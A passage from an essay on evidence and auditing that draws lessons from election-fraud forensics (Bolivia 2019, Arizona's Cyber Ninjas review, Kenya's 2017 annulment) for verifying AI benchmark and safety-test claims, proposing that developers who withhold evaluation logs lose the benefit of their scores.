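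Some participants changed only a few stations or only the first digit of a count, and others swapped the two parties' totals, which leaves the digits unchanged. None of them tried to invent 90 random-looking numbers. The experiment shows that a clean result on this test is very weak evidence that an election was honest, though it didn't measure false alarms.

Turnout can be more informative. Stuffing ballot boxes raises both turnout and one party's share of the vote, so stations where both are extremely high look suspicious. But an honest campaign that brings its supporters to the polls can produce a similar pattern.

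Mebane uses a statistical model to estimate how many votes at each polling station are fraudulent. For Uganda's 2006 presidential election, it flagged 4,625 of 19,750 stations, although courts had confirmed only 355 cases of malpractice. Courts were more likely to have confirmed an allegation where the model's estimate was higher, so the estimates contain some information. The courts probably also missed some fraud, but treating every flagged station as proof of fraud would still be reckless.

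For the 2004 presidential election in Ohio, the model flagged 1,929 of 11,364 precincts and about 178,000 votes. Mebane puts "frauds" in quotation marks and checks whether the flagged precincts were near very large churches, presumably because a turnout drive at a church could produce the same pattern.

### A false alarm in Bolivia

Bolivia's presidential election of October 2019 shows how much damage a mistaken analysis can do. President Evo Morales needed a lead of 10 percentage points to avoid a runoff. With about 83% of the polling tables counted, he led by 7.87 points. The authorities then stopped publishing results for nearly a day, and when they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points. The Organization of American States (OAS), which had observed the election, reported "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count".

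Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, found that the apparent late surge came from mistakes in the OAS's analysis. The OAS had fitted a curve to the results before and after the 95% point with a method known to give misleading values at the edge of the data. When Idrobo and colleagues used a standard alternative, the jump disappeared. In another graph, the OAS had sorted the times alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came directly after 7:01 a.m. Sorting them chronologically removed the apparent surge there too.

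There was an innocent explanation for Morales's gains as the count went on. Randomly chosen voters ran each polling table, and the count tended to take slightly longer where people had less education. Those places favoured Morales. The system was so fast that a ten-minute delay could move a table from the 36th to the 46th percentile of reporting times. Officials also checked the waiting tally sheets in random order, so any pause could cause a sudden jump when they started again.

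The OAS report raised other concerns, and Idrobo and colleagues don't claim the election was free of fraud. But the alleged surge helped turn opinion against Morales, who resigned at the military's request and fled to Mexico. The claim was most influential in the first few weeks, long before anyone had checked the calculations.

### Forensic tests on benchmark scores

The last-digit test doesn't carry over well, because a benchmark usually produces one score per model instead of hundreds of separate counts. Simple arithmetic can still help. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, but a single run on 500 items can produce 74.8% or 75.0%, not 74.9%. A single run on 477 items can't produce 74.9% either, though an average of several runs could. A score like this can show that an announcement left something out, but not that anyone cheated.

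Other tests look for memorised answers. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did better on programming problems that closely resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorisation would produce such gaps, but familiar types of problem may also be easier for everyone. As in Bolivia, an analyst has to work out what an honest result would look like before calling a pattern suspicious. Publishing the data and code would let others find mistakes quickly.

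Auditors of benchmarks make programming mistakes too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check of five benchmarks with two models, in which two bugs produced plausible, publishable numbers before anyone looked at the detailed outputs. One affected the order of the answers in a test of truthfulness, and the other cut off part of the data in a test of toxic language. The paper recommends that auditors publish a history of such errors, saying when and how they found each one and which results it affected. One small audit can't show how common the problem is, but the advice is sound, because someone who accuses a developer of fraud should be at least as open about their own work as they expect the developer to be.

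### Sham reviews

A well-known example of unqualified auditors is from Arizona. After the 2020 US presidential election, the state senate hired the company Cyber Ninjas to review all 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County. Adler (2022), in *De-Weaponizing and Standardizing the Post-Election Audit*, reports that the company had never audited an election and that its owner had already supported claims that the vote was rigged. Its staff looked for bamboo fibres to test a theory that the ballots came from Asia. Counters tried to record votes as ballots went past on spinning wheels, and an election expert who watched saw no way for them to catch their mistakes.

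Cyber Ninjas made volunteer observers sign nondisclosure agreements and published its procedures only after a judge ordered it to. It also guarded the county's voting equipment so poorly that Arizona's secretary of state could no longer vouch for the equipment, and the county spent over $3 million replacing it. Two accredited testing laboratories had separately examined the equipment and found no major problems.

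State law generally doesn't stop a legislature from hiring someone like this, and election auditors had no formal credential when Adler was writing. Adler suggests creating one, along with national standards or state auditing offices. AI audits have the same weakness, since the White House accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor. An incompetent AI auditor could falsely accuse a developer or approve a dangerous system.

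Most of the principles Adler collects for telling good election audits from sham ones also apply to AI evaluation. Auditors should have relevant experience and no conflicts of interest, choose their methods in advance, and keep the evidence secure. Audits should also be routine. If auditors recheck the log of every major release, a developer can't dismiss the audit as a political attack, and critics can't demand one only when they dislike the result. Openness is harder to carry over, because AI auditors often have to sign nondisclosure agreements to protect unreleased models and secret test questions. They can still publish their methods and the terms of their access, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face incident.

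Auditors can inspect a copy of a log and leave the original intact, whereas people handling paper ballots can contaminate the only evidence. A bad AI auditor could still leak the test questions.

### When the record-keeper refuses access

All of these checks can fail if the organisation that holds the records refuses to hand them over. Kenya's Supreme Court faced this problem in 2017, when Raila Odinga, who had lost the presidential election of 8 August, claimed that someone had interfered with the electronic results. The evidence was on the election commission's servers.

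According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), the commission objected that opening the servers would endanger their security. The court granted only part of Odinga's request, allowing read-only access with a right to make copies, and appointed two independent computer experts. The commission still didn't provide the required records of who had logged in. It offered a hard disk of logs it had already downloaded and refused to say where they came from. On 29 August it gave partial access at about 3:50 p.m., roughly two hours before the proceedings closed, but nobody could view the logs.

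The court reasoned that the commission had to prove it had followed the law on transmitting the results, because it held the records. The commission had also disobeyed a court order to produce evidence, so the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the missing evidence would have hurt the commission's case. The judges accepted that either outsiders had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and couldn't verify the results, but they didn't have to decide which.

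The commission also announced the result before it had received results from 11,883 of the 40,883 polling stations. In a random sample of 4,299 tally sheets, 269 had no stamp and 481 were carbon copies. The commission's side argued that the proven discrepancies involved only just over 20,000 votes. The court replied that the quality of the process mattered as well as the numbers. On 1 September it annulled the election by four votes to two, and the commission had to hold a new one within 60 days, as the Supreme Court of Kenya recalled in a later judgment.

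### A similar rule for AI developers

A comparable rule for AI would put the burden of proof on whoever holds the logs. A developer that publishes a score would have to keep the full logs for a fixed period, say two years. If a regulator, court or leaderboard made a justified request for particular logs and the developer refused, everyone relying on the score would have to treat it as unproven. A leaderboard would remove it, a government buyer would ignore it, and the developer could no longer use it in advertising.

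For safety tests, the rule would have to be stricter. If a developer says its model can't help with a cyberattack but won't show the logs, a regulator should assume that the model can help until the developer proves otherwise. If the regulator only deleted the result, the developer could still release the model, which may have been its only goal.

Unlike a fine, an adverse inference takes away the benefit of a developer's claim. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access to a general-purpose model, but a rich company might rather pay than reveal a bad result, and the fine alone wouldn't settle whether its claim was true.

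The Kenyan case also suggests some limits on access to records. The court asked for specific records, restricted their use and brought in neutral experts. Without similar limits, a rival could demand logs just to learn a developer's methods. The developer may also have a good reason to refuse, such as an unrepaired security flaw described in the logs, but it should then have to offer the evidence in another way. Kenya's experts said the commission could have opened the logs itself in front of Odinga's agents, and a developer could likewise open its logs in front of an auditor on its own premises.

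Auditors should also conclude no more than the evidence supports. A small research group may have lost its logs through carelessness, just as Kenya's commission may have bungled the transmission of results. Marking the group's score "unverified" would be fair, but calling it fraudulent would require evidence of intent.

This rule would be most effective where a law or contract already requires the test. Otherwise, a developer can usually avoid scrutiny by not publishing a benchmark score. Kenya's commission didn't have that option because it was legally required to hold an election and keep its records.
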